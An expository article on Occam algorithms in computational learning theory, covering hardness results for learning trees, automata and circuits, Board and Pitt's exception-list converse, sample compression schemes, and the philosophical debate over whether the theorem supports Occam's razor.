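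The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to find the fewest nodes in a network that touch every link. Approximating this number within some factor slightly above 1 is already NP-hard. For each network, Koch and colleagues define a labeling that is "yes" exactly when an input marks the two ends of a link. They show that the size of the smallest tree for a padded version of this labeling closely follows the size of the smallest cover. Two cases that are hard to tell apart therefore have smallest trees whose sizes differ by a factor of 1 + δ, for some small constant δ. They then combine r independent copies of the labeling by exclusive or, which is "yes" when an odd number of the copies are "yes". This raises the factor to (1 + δ)^r. If δ were 0.1, 25 copies would give a factor of about 11. The construction takes time n^(O(r)), so it stays efficient only while r is constant.

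An Occam algorithm is allowed polynomial slack, which is much more than a constant factor, so this theorem does not rule out an Occam algorithm for decision trees. Ruling out larger factors requires stronger assumptions. In 1989, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler found an algorithm that takes time n^(O(log s)) and may return a tree of about that size. For n = s = 1,000, n^(log s) is about 10³⁰. As of 2024, nobody had improved on their algorithm in the general case.

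Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) acknowledge in *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* that all lower bounds so far depend on specially constructed distributions. On real data, methods such as XGBoost, which combine many small trees, work very well. The hardness results limit only what a learner can guarantee for every sample, as an Occam algorithm must.

### Finite automata

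A *finite automaton* reads a string one symbol at a time, moving among a fixed set of states, and labels the string according to the state it ends in. Its size is its number of states. If the strings in a sample have total length N, a learner can always build a consistent automaton with about N states by giving each initial segment of each string its own state, which amounts to storing the sample.

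Gold and Angluin showed in 1978 that finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard. Pitt and Warmuth later ruled out approximation within a factor of about N^(1/14), but this was not enough to show that automata are hard to learn. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, closed the gap. For every constant γ > 0, they proved, it is NP-hard to distinguish between two kinds of sample:

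- some automaton with N^γ states is consistent with the sample;
- every consistent automaton has at least N^(1−γ) states.

With N = 1,000,000 and γ = 0.1, these numbers are 4 and about 250,000. So in the worst case an efficient learner can do little better than store the sample, even when a tiny automaton would fit it.

A gap this wide rules out every Occam algorithm, whatever its constants α and β. The strings in these samples are only about log N symbols long, so if an automaton with N^γ states fits the sample, the algorithm must return one with at most N^(αγ+β) states, up to logarithmic factors. Since β is below 1, we can choose γ small enough to make this less than N^(1−γ). For example, with α = 2, β = 1/2 and γ = 0.1, the output has at most about N^0.7 states if a small automaton exists and at least N^0.9 if none does. We could then use the output's size to tell which kind of sample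 the algorithm had received, which would solve an NP-hard problem.

Chalermsook and colleagues use a theorem by Board and Pitt to extend the conclusion from Occam algorithms to all efficient learners that return automata. No such learner exists unless NP = RP. Pitt had asked 25 years earlier whether one exists. The gap is equally wide for formulas in disjunctive normal form, which join conjunctions with OR.

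### Programs and partly specified circuits

Allowing more kinds of hypothesis might make the search easier, since a learner that cannot find a small automaton might find an equivalent small program. Ko asked around 1990 whether learning short, efficient programs is NP-hard, and showed that the most common style of proof in complexity theory could not establish it. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that it is NP-hard under randomized reductions. The problem is to distinguish between two kinds of sources of labeled examples. In the first, some efficient program of size s gives every label correctly. In the second, every program up to n^ε times longer is right barely more than half the time, even with no limit on its running time.

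In this construction, the exponent ε shrinks very slowly as n grows, so the excluded slack grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. This does not rule out an Occam algorithm, which is allowed polynomial slack. Raising the factor to 1.01n would rule out the possibility that NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on typical inputs.

The short program computes *parities*, labels that depend on whether an odd number of certain attributes are "yes". A learner can find a parity that fits a sample by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, but deciding whether a much shorter description exists is hard. Parities still have an Occam algorithm, because the limit on hypothesis length may depend on n and any parity over n attributes takes about n bits to write down. Ten Cate leaves open whether an efficient learner can find a parity whose length is bounded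 in terms of the shortest one that fits, independently of n.

Hirahara's other main result concerns a table of all 2ⁿ instances in which only some labels are given. Finding the smallest circuit that agrees with those labels is NP-hard under randomized reductions, and so is approximating its size within a factor of n^ε for some constant ε > 0. This is the learner's problem when there are few enough attributes to list every instance.

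### Limits from cryptography

For general circuits, the strongest negative results come from cryptography. In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt messages but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt them. An outsider can encrypt as many random bits as desired and use each ciphertext as an example, labeled with the bit it hides. A fairly small circuit that contains the secret key labels all these examples correctly. Given enough of them, an Occam algorithm for circuits would find a consistent circuit of limited size. By the Occam theorem, that circuit would also decrypt most new ciphertexts, which would break the cipher.

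ten Cate uses results of this kind to determine which connectives allow an Occam algorithm for formulas, building on a classification by Dalmau. If formulas may use only AND, only OR or only NOT (with or without the constants "yes" and "no"), an Occam algorithm exists, and its limit does not depend on the number of attributes. If they may use only exclusive or, one exists, but its known limit does depend on that number. For every richer set of connectives there is none, if at least one of three problems is intractable: factoring certain large numbers, inverting the RSA cipher, or recognizing squares modulo a composite number. AND together with OR is already too rich, and so is the majority of three inputs on its own.

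The same classification holds for circuits, including the ones with AND, OR and NOT gates in Christiano's question. For every set of connectives, an efficient algorithm can still find some consistent formula of polynomial size whenever one exists. It is harder to find one whose size grows more slowly than the sample.

Pirnay, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2022), in *An in-principle super-polynomial quantum advantage for approximating combinatorial optimization problems*, derive a limit of almost the same form as the bound that defines an Occam algorithm. Following Kearns and Valiant, they build optimization problems whose good solutions would yield an automaton that decrypts RSA. If RSA is secure, then for any constants α ≥ 1 and β < 1/4, no efficient classical algorithm always finds a solution of value at most opt^α · |I|^β, where opt is the optimal value and |I| is the length of the problem's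 description. A large quantum computer could do so by factoring the number on which the cipher depends. All three of ten Cate's problems also become easy for anyone who can factor large numbers, so those limits apply only to classical learners.

In *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) connect circuit learning to NP-hardness under two assumptions. They assume that secure obfuscation exists, meaning that a program can be scrambled to hide how it works while still working. They also assume, roughly, that no proof system for propositional logic comes close to having the shortest proofs for every true formula. Under these assumptions, it is NP-hard to distinguish a source of examples that some circuit of size s labels perfectly from one on which no circuit of size subexponential in s does noticeably better than chance.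 This gap is wide enough to rule out Occam algorithms because subexponential slack exceeds every polynomial. The result requires every possible input to have some chance of appearing among the examples, so the difficulty does not come from inputs the learner could never see.

### The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis

Some of the sharpest bounds in this area rested on a premise that turned out to be false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which is an OR of three variables or their negations. According to the *exponential-time hypothesis*, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm takes time

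2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

multiplied by a polynomial. The saving appears slowly. If we leave aside the constant hidden in the O and take logarithms to base 2, the factor log log n / √(log n) falls to one half only at n = 2²⁵⁶. But it does go to zero, so no constant c works.

The algorithm does not affect P ≠ NP, because its running time still exceeds every polynomial. It does refute two variants of the hypothesis, because both imply the original. The randomized form makes the same claim about randomized algorithms, and the gap form makes it about a version of 3-SAT that only requires an approximate answer. Fortnow points out that the conclusions people drew from the hypothesis may still be true, but they now need other proofs.

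The bounds for decision trees rest on different assumptions, only some of which have been refuted. In the following table, the target has s = n leaves, and the learner must return a decision tree in polynomial time unless the table gives a longer time.

| Tree that no efficient learner can guarantee | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| exactly s leaves | NP ≠ RP | none |
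| at most C · s leaves, for any constant C | NP ≠ RP | none |
| at most s^(1+o(1)) leaves | no randomized algorithm solves satisfiability in time n^(polylog n) | none |
| any number of leaves | W[1] ≠ FPT | not refuted, but less well supported |
| any number of leaves, with error 1/poly(n) | randomized exponential-time hypothesis | premise false |
| polynomially many leaves, even in time n^(o(log n)) | gap exponential-time hypothesis | premise false |

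The assumption W[1] ≠ FPT implies that no algorithm can find k mutually linked nodes in a network of n nodes in time f(k) · n^c, for any function f and any fixed c. The exponential-time hypothesis implies this assumption but can no longer be used to support it. If the assumption is true, no efficient learner for decision trees returns decision trees, so no Occam algorithm for them does either. The new algorithm does not refute the assumption about n^(polylog n), because it takes far longer than n^(polylog n) time.

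The refutation also affects a result published three months earlier. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) showed that, for samples described by N bits, approximating the size of the smallest consistent circuit without NOT gates within a factor of N^(1−ε) takes time N^(Ω(log N)). The proof assumed the randomized exponential-time hypothesis, so the bound no longer has a proof.

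The construction may still be useful with a weaker premise. It turns a 3-SAT problem with n variables into a learning problem of size 2^(O(√n)), so a polynomial-time solution to the learning problem would apparently solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(√n)). The October algorithm is much slower than that. If 3-SAT takes longer than 2^(O(√n)), there is still no polynomial-time approximation, but the more precise bound on the running time no longer follows.

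The hardness result for minimizing partly specified circuits is unaffected. Ilango's 2020 proof relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, according to Carmosino, Dang and Jackman in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, but Hirahara's proof does not. The new algorithm also does not refute Goldberg and colleagues' two assumptions. They imply that some NP problems need circuits larger than 2^(n^(o(1))), and Fortnow writes that the algorithm does not come close to solving 3-SAT that fast.

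### When every label is known

The *minimum circuit size problem* provides all of a function's labels, whereas a learner is missing most of them. Given the full table of a function's 2ⁿ values and a number s, the problem is to decide whether some circuit of size at most s computes the function. Nobody knows whether this is NP-hard. Leonid Levin, a founder of NP-completeness theory, reportedly delayed publishing his work on the theory because he hoped to include this problem. Jackman (2026), in *XOR-SE in PTIME*, still listed the question as open in March 2026, and Cavalar and colleagues treated resolving it as a distant goal in July. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in their October survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, say that the corresponding problem for short, fast programs is not known to be NP-complete either.

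An efficient algorithm for measuring circuit size is still unlikely to exist. Murray and Williams, in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*, note that such an algorithm would rule out pseudorandom functions, which are basic tools of cryptography. Pseudorandom functions have small circuits, but no efficient test can tell them from random ones. Almost all random functions need enormous circuits, so an efficient algorithm that measured circuit size could tell the two apart.

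Proving NP-hardness is also difficult because a standard reduction would have to produce functions that provably need large circuits, and researchers know very few ways to prove that about any specific function. A randomized reduction could avoid this obstacle by using random functions. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) shows that satisfiability reduces to the problem if the algorithms and circuits can consult a shared random function.

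*Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* (Mazor and Pass, 2024) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that reductions of a common kind, which also translate solutions of one problem into solutions of the other, cannot establish that approximate minimization is NP-complete. In 2025, Hirahara and Ilango used a different kind of reduction to show that minimization is NP-hard to approximate within a constant factor, but they relied on strong assumptions and their reductions take quasipolynomial time.

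Exhaustive search finds the smallest circuit by trying all circuits in order of size. If that circuit has s gates, the search takes time 2^(O(s log s)). For s = 20, s log s is about 86, which gives roughly 10²⁶ candidates, so the method is practical only for circuits with a handful of gates.

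## Whether learning requires compression, and the role of exception lists

The Occam theorem guarantees a PAC learner for any class that has an efficient Occam algorithm. In 1989, Blumer and colleagues left open the converse, whether every class with a PAC learner also has an Occam algorithm. The hardness result for learning finite automata depends on the answer.

In *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, Board and Pitt (1992; first appeared in 1990) proved the converse for the many classes that are *closed under exception lists*. Roughly, this means that we can reverse a hypothesis's answer on a few instances without leaving the class or making the hypothesis much larger. Such a class is PAC learnable if and only if it has an Occam algorithm, which Board and Pitt interpret as an equivalence between learning and data compression.

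### Closure under exception lists

An exception list is a finite set E of instances on which we reverse a hypothesis's answer. Keinath-Esmail defines a class as closed under exception lists if there is an algorithm, ExList, and a polynomial p such that, for every concept c of size s over n attributes and every set E of e instances, ExList halts within p(n, s, e) steps and outputs a concept in the same class that disagrees with c exactly on the instances in E. The polynomial also limits the size of the output, because an algorithm cannot write more than its running time allows.

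Boolean circuits have this property. For each exception, n − 1 AND gates can check whether the input matches it, with at most n NOT gates shared among all the checks. Another e − 1 OR gates combine the checks, and four more gates reverse the answer of c whenever one of them succeeds. The new circuit has at most

size(c) + en + n + 3

gates, so with 100 attributes each exception after the first adds at most 100 gates. A particular exception may be cheaper. If the target is "attribute 1 is yes and attribute 3 is no" and the exception is 1101, this method gives ten gates, whereas four are enough.

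To add an exception to a decision tree, we replace the leaf it reaches with a chain of checks on the attributes not yet tested on that path. This adds at most n leaves per exception. In a finite automaton, we add a state for each prefix of each exception. These states track the input while it matches an exception, then return it to the original automaton when it stops matching. The number of new states is at most the total length of the exceptions plus one. Keinath-Esmail's list of closed classes also includes Boolean formulas, arbitrary programs, and decision lists whose conditions can be conjunctions of any length. Decision lists that check one attribute at a time are not closed.

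Conjunctions are not closed either. A conjunction that leaves j attributes free accepts exactly 2^j instances. The target in the running example accepts four instances. Reversing its answer on 1101 leaves three, which is not a power of two. The theorem therefore does not apply to learners that must return conjunctions, although the striking-out procedure already gives them an Occam algorithm.

### Building an Occam algorithm from a learner

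A PAC learner runs in time polynomial in n, size(c), 1/ε and 1/δ, which already limits the length of the hypothesis it can write. If ε and δ are fixed, this limit does not grow with the sample. But the learner's hypothesis may mislabel a fraction ε of the instances, while an Occam algorithm has to fit every example.

We could try to make the hypothesis consistent with the sample by demanding a very small error ε, but it might then be too long to compress the sample. The PAC guarantee holds for every distribution, including the one that gives each of the m examples in the sample probability 1/m. On that distribution, a hypothesis with error below 1/m makes no mistakes on the sample. But the limit on its size may grow like 1/ε or some higher power of 1/ε, so with ε below 1/m, the hypothesis could be as long as the sample.

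Board and Pitt instead accept some mistakes and correct them afterwards. Suppose that, with the other quantities fixed, the length of the learner's hypothesis grows at most like (1/ε)^k for some constant k. Their construction has three steps.

1. Set ε = m^(−1/(k+1)) and run the learner. Each time it requests an example, pick one of the m examples in the sample at random, with equal probabilities and with repetition allowed.
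2. Compare the resulting hypothesis with the sample and put every instance that it mislabels in a set E.
3. Use ExList to reverse the hypothesis's answers on E, and return the result.

The result is consistent with the sample. If the learner succeeded, E contains at most εm = m^(k/(k+1)) instances. The factor (1/ε)^k in the length of the learner's hypothesis is also m^(k/(k+1)). This choice of ε balances the two, since a smaller ε would make the hypothesis grow faster and a larger one would lengthen the list. Because k/(k+1) is below 1, the total length grows more slowly than the sample, provided that each exception adds a limited amount.

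For a sample of a million examples with n = 100 attributes and k = 1, ε is 0.001, so at most 1,000 exceptions remain. Each takes 100 bits to write down, and its label needs no extra bits because it is always the opposite of the hypothesis's output. The list therefore takes about 100,000 bits, compared with 1,000,000 for the sample's labels. If the learner's own hypothesis takes n/ε bits, it adds another 100,000, bringing the total to one fifth of the bits needed for the labels.

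The saving depends on the length of the sample:

| Examples | ε | Exceptions, at most | Bits for the list | Share of the label bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

With 10,000 examples, the list alone is as long as the labels. With more data, the list grows but becomes a smaller share of the total.

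The learner fails with probability up to δ, and the exception list may then be too long. Because the algorithm has the whole sample, it can detect this by counting the mistakes, and it can run the learner again with new random draws. If each run succeeds with probability at least one half, the probability that twenty runs all fail is below one in a million. The construction therefore gives a randomized Occam algorithm whose output is always consistent and, with high probability, short.

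The definition of closure allows the output of ExList to grow like e², so 1,000 exceptions could take a million bits. In the constructions above for circuits, trees and automata, the size grows only in proportion to e. The VC dimension version of the theorem avoids this dependence on length. If a class of hypotheses has VC dimension d, and we allow reversals on up to l points, the VC dimension D of the enlarged class satisfies D/log D ≤ d + l + 2, however long ExList's output is. For d = 10 and l = 1,000, D is below 14,000. But the exponent of m in the bound rises from k/(k+1) to 1 − 1/(k+1)², or from 1/2 to 3/4 when k = 1.

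The equivalence is about whether algorithms exist and is a poor guide to using them. The Occam theorem requires far more examples as β rises, so converting a learner into an Occam algorithm and then applying the theorem would give a much weaker guarantee than the original.

Closure under exception lists is needed only to correct the last few mistakes. Keinath-Esmail defines an "approximate Occam algorithm" as one whose hypothesis fits at least (1 − ε)m of the examples, and shows that every PAC learner is one, whatever the class. The proof uses the same construction without the exception list. Because the Occam theorem tolerates a small fraction of mistakes, approximate compression also implies learning, even for classes that are not closed.

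### The dependence on δ

Board and Pitt's version of an Occam algorithm receives δ and a limit s on the target's size, and may return larger hypotheses as δ shrinks. The original definition does not allow this. If the bound on hypothesis size is proportional to 1/δ, reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million permits hypotheses 10,000 times as large. Other researchers had meanwhile relied on the converse in hardness proofs for automata, decision trees and decision lists, and in designing a method for prefetching data.

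Keinath-Esmail addressed this gap in a paper of 2023, revised in September 2025. The proof replaces s and δ with a single number y, which the algorithm works out from the length of its sample. Let p(ε, n, y) be a bound on the learner's running time when the size limit is y and the permitted probability of failure is 1/y. The algorithm picks a y for which

p(ε, n, y) ≤ m < p(ε, n, 2y)

and runs the learner with those settings. If m is large enough, y is at least s + 1/δ, so the settings are at least as strict as the true s and δ require, even though the algorithm knows neither. Board and Pitt's construction then gives a bound that is a polynomial in n and y, multiplied by a power of m below 1.

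To turn this into a bound in n and s, the proof treats m, and therefore y, as polynomially related to s and 1/δ. That is reasonable for a PAC learner, whose sample size depends on those quantities. It is less satisfactory for an Occam algorithm, because y keeps growing with m and the algorithm has to meet its limit on samples of every length.

For randomized algorithms, repeated runs remove δ from the bound without this assumption. The algorithm runs the learner with δ = 1/2 and starts again if too many mistakes remain. Greater confidence takes more runs but does not lengthen the hypothesis. If s is unknown, the algorithm can try 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with several runs at each value, until a run leaves at most εm mistakes. With high probability, it stops before its guess reaches 2s. The converse therefore holds with a bound that does not depend on δ, as long as the Occam algorithm is allowed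 to occasionally output a hypothesis that exceeds the bound.

### Keeping examples instead of writing a hypothesis

In 1986, Littlestone and Warmuth proposed measuring compression by the number of examples needed to rebuild a hypothesis, rather than the number of bits in it. Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, define a *sample compression scheme* of size k as a pair of functions. The compression function selects at most k labeled examples from the sample. The reconstruction function uses only those examples to produce a hypothesis, which must be consistent with the entire sample. In extended versions, the reconstruction function also receives a short message of b bits.

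The standard example is a rectangle in the plane with sides parallel to the axes, where the points inside are positive. The compression function keeps the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive points, and the reconstruction function draws the smallest rectangle that contains them. That rectangle contains every positive point in the sample, and it contains no negative point because it lies inside the target rectangle. Four examples are therefore enough for a sample of any size.

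The conjunctions in the running example compress in the same way. If the sample contains the positive examples 1100 and 1001, we can discard the rest of the sample, since striking out literals using these two alone gives the target.

A scheme of this kind does not compress data in the ordinary sense, because it does not preserve the positions of the discarded points. The four corners of a rectangle are enough to recover the labels of those points, but only once their positions are supplied. Floyd and Warmuth also distinguish it from the *minimum description length principle*, which recommends the hypothesis that minimizes the combined length of its own description and of the data it predicts wrongly. Board and Pitt's construction is closer to that principle because it outputs a hypothesis and a list of corrections.

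Sample compression implies learning by an argument much like the proof of the Occam theorem. The reconstructed hypothesis depends on the sample, so we cannot fix it in advance. But we can fix the positions of the i examples that the scheme keeps, together with the message. The hypothesis then depends only on those i examples, and the other m − i serve as an independent test. The union bound runs over all choices of positions and messages. In their October survey, Goldberg and colleagues give the resulting limit on the probability of a bad hypothesis as

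2^b · Σ C(m, i) · e^(−ε(m−i)), summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of m. For rectangles, with k = 4, b = 0 and ε = δ = 0.01, about 3,400 examples are enough. The VC dimension of rectangles is also 4, and the dimension-based bound given earlier requires about 33,000. If a scheme keeps no examples and puts a full description of the hypothesis in the message, we are back at the original Occam theorem.

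### The sample compression conjecture

Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether the converse also holds, that is, whether every class of finite VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. Floyd and Warmuth asked whether a size proportional to d is enough, which became known as the sample compression conjecture. In the 1990s, Freund and, separately, Helmbold and Warmuth found schemes that keep on the order of d log m examples, which still grows with the sample size m. Moran and Yehudayoff answered the first question in 2016 with a scheme of size 2^(O(d)).

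The exponential bound remained the best known for ten years. In November 2026, *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proved that O(d² log² d) examples and a message of O(d log² d) bits are always enough. Cogentic, an AI system that coordinates several agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof without hints about the approach, at a cost of about $344. Its first scheme had size roughly d^16, and the system reduced the exponent in several stages. The human authors then simplified the proof.

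The reconstructed hypothesis is a weighted vote among concepts in the class. Before seeing any data, we fix an arbitrary order on the concepts. The scheme keeps a set W of sample points without their labels. For each labeling of W that the class can produce, the earliest concept that produces it becomes a voter. There are at most (|W| + 1)^d voters, and the reconstruction function can identify them from W alone.

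The weights come from a second, shorter list of points, this time with labels. The compression function starts with equal weights. In each round, it finds the sample point where the vote does worst, records it, and lowers the weight of the voters that get it wrong. After O(d log d) rounds, the average of the weights used gives a vote that is correct on the whole sample. The reconstruction function repeats the updates using the recorded points.

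This works only if the voters can be weighted so that, at every sample point, those giving the wrong label hold at most a quarter of the weight. The difficult part is finding a W that allows this. The proof builds W in rounds and tracks an entropy, which measures how evenly a certain distribution over concepts is spread among the labelings of W. Each round either completes W or raises the entropy by more than 1/128 of a bit. The entropy cannot exceed d log₂(|W| + 1), which grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, so the process ends after O(d log d) rounds. Each round adds O(d log d) points, which gives the near-quadratic total.

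The constants are so large that even for d = 1 the proof allows W to contain more than two billion points. The result is therefore about how the size of W grows with d, and it has no practical use as it stands.

The conjecture that O(d) examples are enough was still open after this result. *Labeled Compression Schemes for Concept Classes of Finite Functions* (Li, 2026) took up the conjecture for such classes in March. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved many other problems in theoretical computer science, but the index in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has no entry for sample compression. Fortnow (2026) described the release in his blog post *Open No More*. Cai and colleagues still listed the linear bound as unresolved in November. Some classes need at least d examples whatever the message contains, but no known class with yes-or-no labels needs more than d.

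This converse is broader than Board and Pitt's in that it covers every class of finite VC dimension, closed or not, but narrower in that it doesn't guarantee an efficient way to find the compressed sample or rebuild the hypothesis. It also depends on a limited number of labels. Cai and colleagues cite Pabbaraju's result that some class with infinitely many possible labels is learnable even though the size of any compression scheme for it must grow with the sample.

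### The price of an exception

Board and Pitt use exception lists to correct mistakes, but ExList accepts any finite set of instances, so it can also reverse correct answers. In a class that is closed under exception lists, adding a few arbitrary exceptions therefore always makes a hypothesis only slightly larger.

For circuits, the formula above gives the amount each exception adds to the circuit's size. Suppose the target has 100 attributes and takes 1,000 gates. A learner that may return a circuit twice that size can include the target and eight exceptions, at any eight of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible instances. If none of the eight appears in the sample, the altered circuit is consistent with all the data, even if the exceptions amount to unwanted behavior. As the sample grows, each exception still adds the same amount, but the size limit for an Occam algorithm with β above zero rises, so more data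 can leave room for more exceptions.

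## Whether the theorem favors simple hypotheses

A circuit with eight arbitrary exceptions can satisfy the Occam theorem, although nobody would call such exceptions simple. It is therefore less obvious than the theorem's name suggests that it supports Occam's razor. Nobody in the debate disputes the proof, but people disagree about whether it gives us a reason to prefer simple hypotheses and, if so, what kind.

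### Short descriptions and small numbers

In the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, Kearns and Vazirani write that the theorem provides a "formal justification of the Occam principle", though in a restricted setting. They equate simplicity with a short description, and the theorem connects short descriptions with low error on new examples. They add that the number of hypotheses the learner chooses from is an equally good measure of succinctness, since a short string is enough to pick one out of a small set, while most hypotheses in a large set need long strings.

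The dispute is about this equivalence. A set of hypotheses with short descriptions must be small, because there are few short strings, but a small set can consist of hypotheses with very long descriptions.

Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, nine years before the Occam theorem. Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024) reports that Pearl derived similar results about short descriptions and then called the role of simplicity "only incidental". Any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results.

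### Herrmann's anti-Occam algorithm

Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) develops the objection into an argument against the textbook reading:

1. The proof uses only the number of hypotheses that the learner could return. Length matters only because it limits this number.
2. Any other set of the same size, chosen before the learner sees the sample, therefore has the same bound. One such set contains the most complex hypotheses.
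3. If the original theorem justified a preference for simple hypotheses, this parallel theorem would justify a preference for complex ones.

Herrmann concludes that the theorem does not support Occam's razor at all.

With four attributes, for example, there are 65,536 possible labelings, which we can rank by the number of gates in each one's smallest circuit. Suppose one learner searches only the 1,000 simplest labelings and another only the 1,000 most complex. At ε = δ = 0.01, the counting bound is about 1,150 examples for both.

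The bound is useful only if the learner finds a consistent hypothesis. Let the target be "attribute 1 is yes and attribute 3 is no", and let all sixteen instances be equally likely. A sample of 1,150 examples almost certainly includes every instance, so only the target's labeling fits the sample. That labeling needs only two gates and is not among the 1,000 most complex, so the second learner has no consistent hypothesis to return.

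Herrmann allows for this by requiring a similarity property, meaning that even a restricted set contains something close enough to the target to fit the sample. Herrmann argues that an Occam algorithm needs this property too, because nobody knows beforehand that the target is among the short hypotheses. In a conference abstract for the paper, Herrmann calls this the unstated assumption "doing most of the work".

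### Long rules with prime serial numbers

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, had already described a small set of very long rules. If all possible classification rules are numbered in some order, the set contains those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples.

With 1,000 examples, there are 168 such primes. The rule for m = 2 has serial number 16, but writing down the serial number takes about 7,300 bits for m = 5 and about 2.3 million bits for m = 7. For m = 997, the largest of these primes, the number of bits itself has nearly 3,000 digits. Even so, the probability that any of the 168 rules has an error above 1% and still fits all 1,000 examples is at most 0.7%. Ordinary 1,000-bit hypotheses need about 70,000 examples for a comparable guarantee.

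Shalizi concludes that the proof depends on short rules being few, not on their being simple. A random set of rules would do as well if it were equally small. Shalizi also objects that Occam's razor is about finding the truth, whereas the theorem is about prediction. A model known to be false sometimes predicts better than the correct one.

Ming Li, a co-author of the Kolmogorov-complexity version of the theorem, answered the anti-Occam idea in Leuenberger's mailing-list thread *Occam's razor justification, missing page number* (2024). Li wrote that if a learner favors a few "complex" hypotheses, their Kolmogorov complexity must be low because there are only a few of them. This is true of Shalizi's rules, since a short program can generate the list and 8 more bits can pick out a rule, but it is not true of every small set. If we choose 168 long rules at random, each probably has high Kolmogorov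 complexity and can be described briefly only to someone who already has the list.

### Making sure the target is on the list

In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025), Keinath-Esmail and Louis replied to Herrmann that in general there is no set of "most complex" hypotheses, because a hypothesis has a shortest description but no longest one. For instance, adding two NOT gates in a row makes a circuit longer without changing its answers, and this can be repeated indefinitely.

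The four-attribute example avoided this problem by counting each labeling once, at its smallest size. Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that finding the shortest description is NP-hard for some classes, so a learner may be unable to construct such a ranking. Shalizi has much sympathy with their reply but does not think it fair to call anti-Occam algorithms ill-defined. Shalizi writes that such algorithms are well-defined once someone fixes a way of representing hypotheses, and that Occam algorithms depend on the representation too.

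The more important part of the reply is that an Occam algorithm, as originally defined, always has the target among its candidates, because its limit on hypothesis length is never below the target's length. No similarity property is needed. A learner that doesn't know the target's length can start with the shortest descriptions and raise the limit until something fits. Every target has a finite length, so the search is certain to reach it. Shalizi's learner, by contrast, succeeds only if the target, or something close to it, happens to have one of the special serial numbers.

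An anti-Occam learner could try to ensure that the target is among its candidates by keeping every labeling above some minimum complexity. Keinath-Esmail and Louis show that this leaves far too many candidates. With n attributes there are 2^(2ⁿ) labelings, and removing the simple ones hardly changes that number. For n = 20 and ε = 0.01, the counting bound is about 73 million examples, although only about a million different instances exist.

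The reply succeeds against Herrmann's claim that Occam algorithms need a similarity property, as long as the length limit can grow. A learner with a fixed limit of 1,000 bits still has to assume that some hypothesis of that length is close to the target. The reply does not depend on description length specifically, since Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that another discrete measure with a natural lower bound could replace it. Such a measure would also have to leave only finitely many candidates at each level. Counting the letter "e" in a rule's statement would not work, because infinitely many rules can be stated without that letter.

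They agree with Herrmann that the theorem does not make simple hypotheses more credible. They cite the *no-free-lunch theorem*, according to which all learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible target. Suppose instances have four binary attributes and a learner has seen ten of the sixteen possible instances. The other six can be labeled in 64 ways, all compatible with the data. Across these labelings, any hypothesis gets three of the six wrong on average, whether its description is short or long. Simplicity helps only if simple targets are more common than this average assumes.

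Herrmann had also complained that the theorem runs in the wrong direction, since it would be more interesting if learnability implied that an Occam algorithm exists. Board and Pitt had already proved this for classes closed under exception lists. Keinath-Esmail and Louis do not think their result justifies the textbook reading, because it shows that a learnable class of this kind has an Occam algorithm, not that the algorithm is better than other learners. In their view, the value of Occam algorithms is pragmatic. They suggest that the 1987 paper's remarks about Occam's razor were "decorative prose", meant to make a technical result more appealing.

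### The choice of description language

The length of a hypothesis depends on the language used to state it. In English, Goodman's rule about emeralds is longer than the ordinary one. In a language whose basic color words are "grue" (green until 2030, then blue) and "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green), Goodman's rule is "emeralds are grue," and the ordinary rule is longer because it must include the date.

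The difference can be enormous even between standard kinds of hypothesis. A circuit with AND, OR and NOT gates can compute the rule "an odd number of the 100 attributes are yes" with 396 gates, four for each of 99 exclusive-or operations. A decision tree for the same rule needs 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, because every path must check all 100 attributes.

The language also affects how hard a hypothesis is to find, and longer hypotheses can be easier to find. Keinath-Esmail and Louis note that when the target is an OR of three conjunctions, finding a consistent hypothesis of the same form is NP-hard. But we can rewrite any such rule as an AND of ORs, each with at most three requirements, and a consistent rule of that form is easy to find by striking out the ORs that a positive example fails. If each of the three conjunctions has ten requirements, the rewriting turns 30 requirements into as many as 1,000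 ORs. Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore regard dependence on the language as a fact about learning, not a defect of the theorem.

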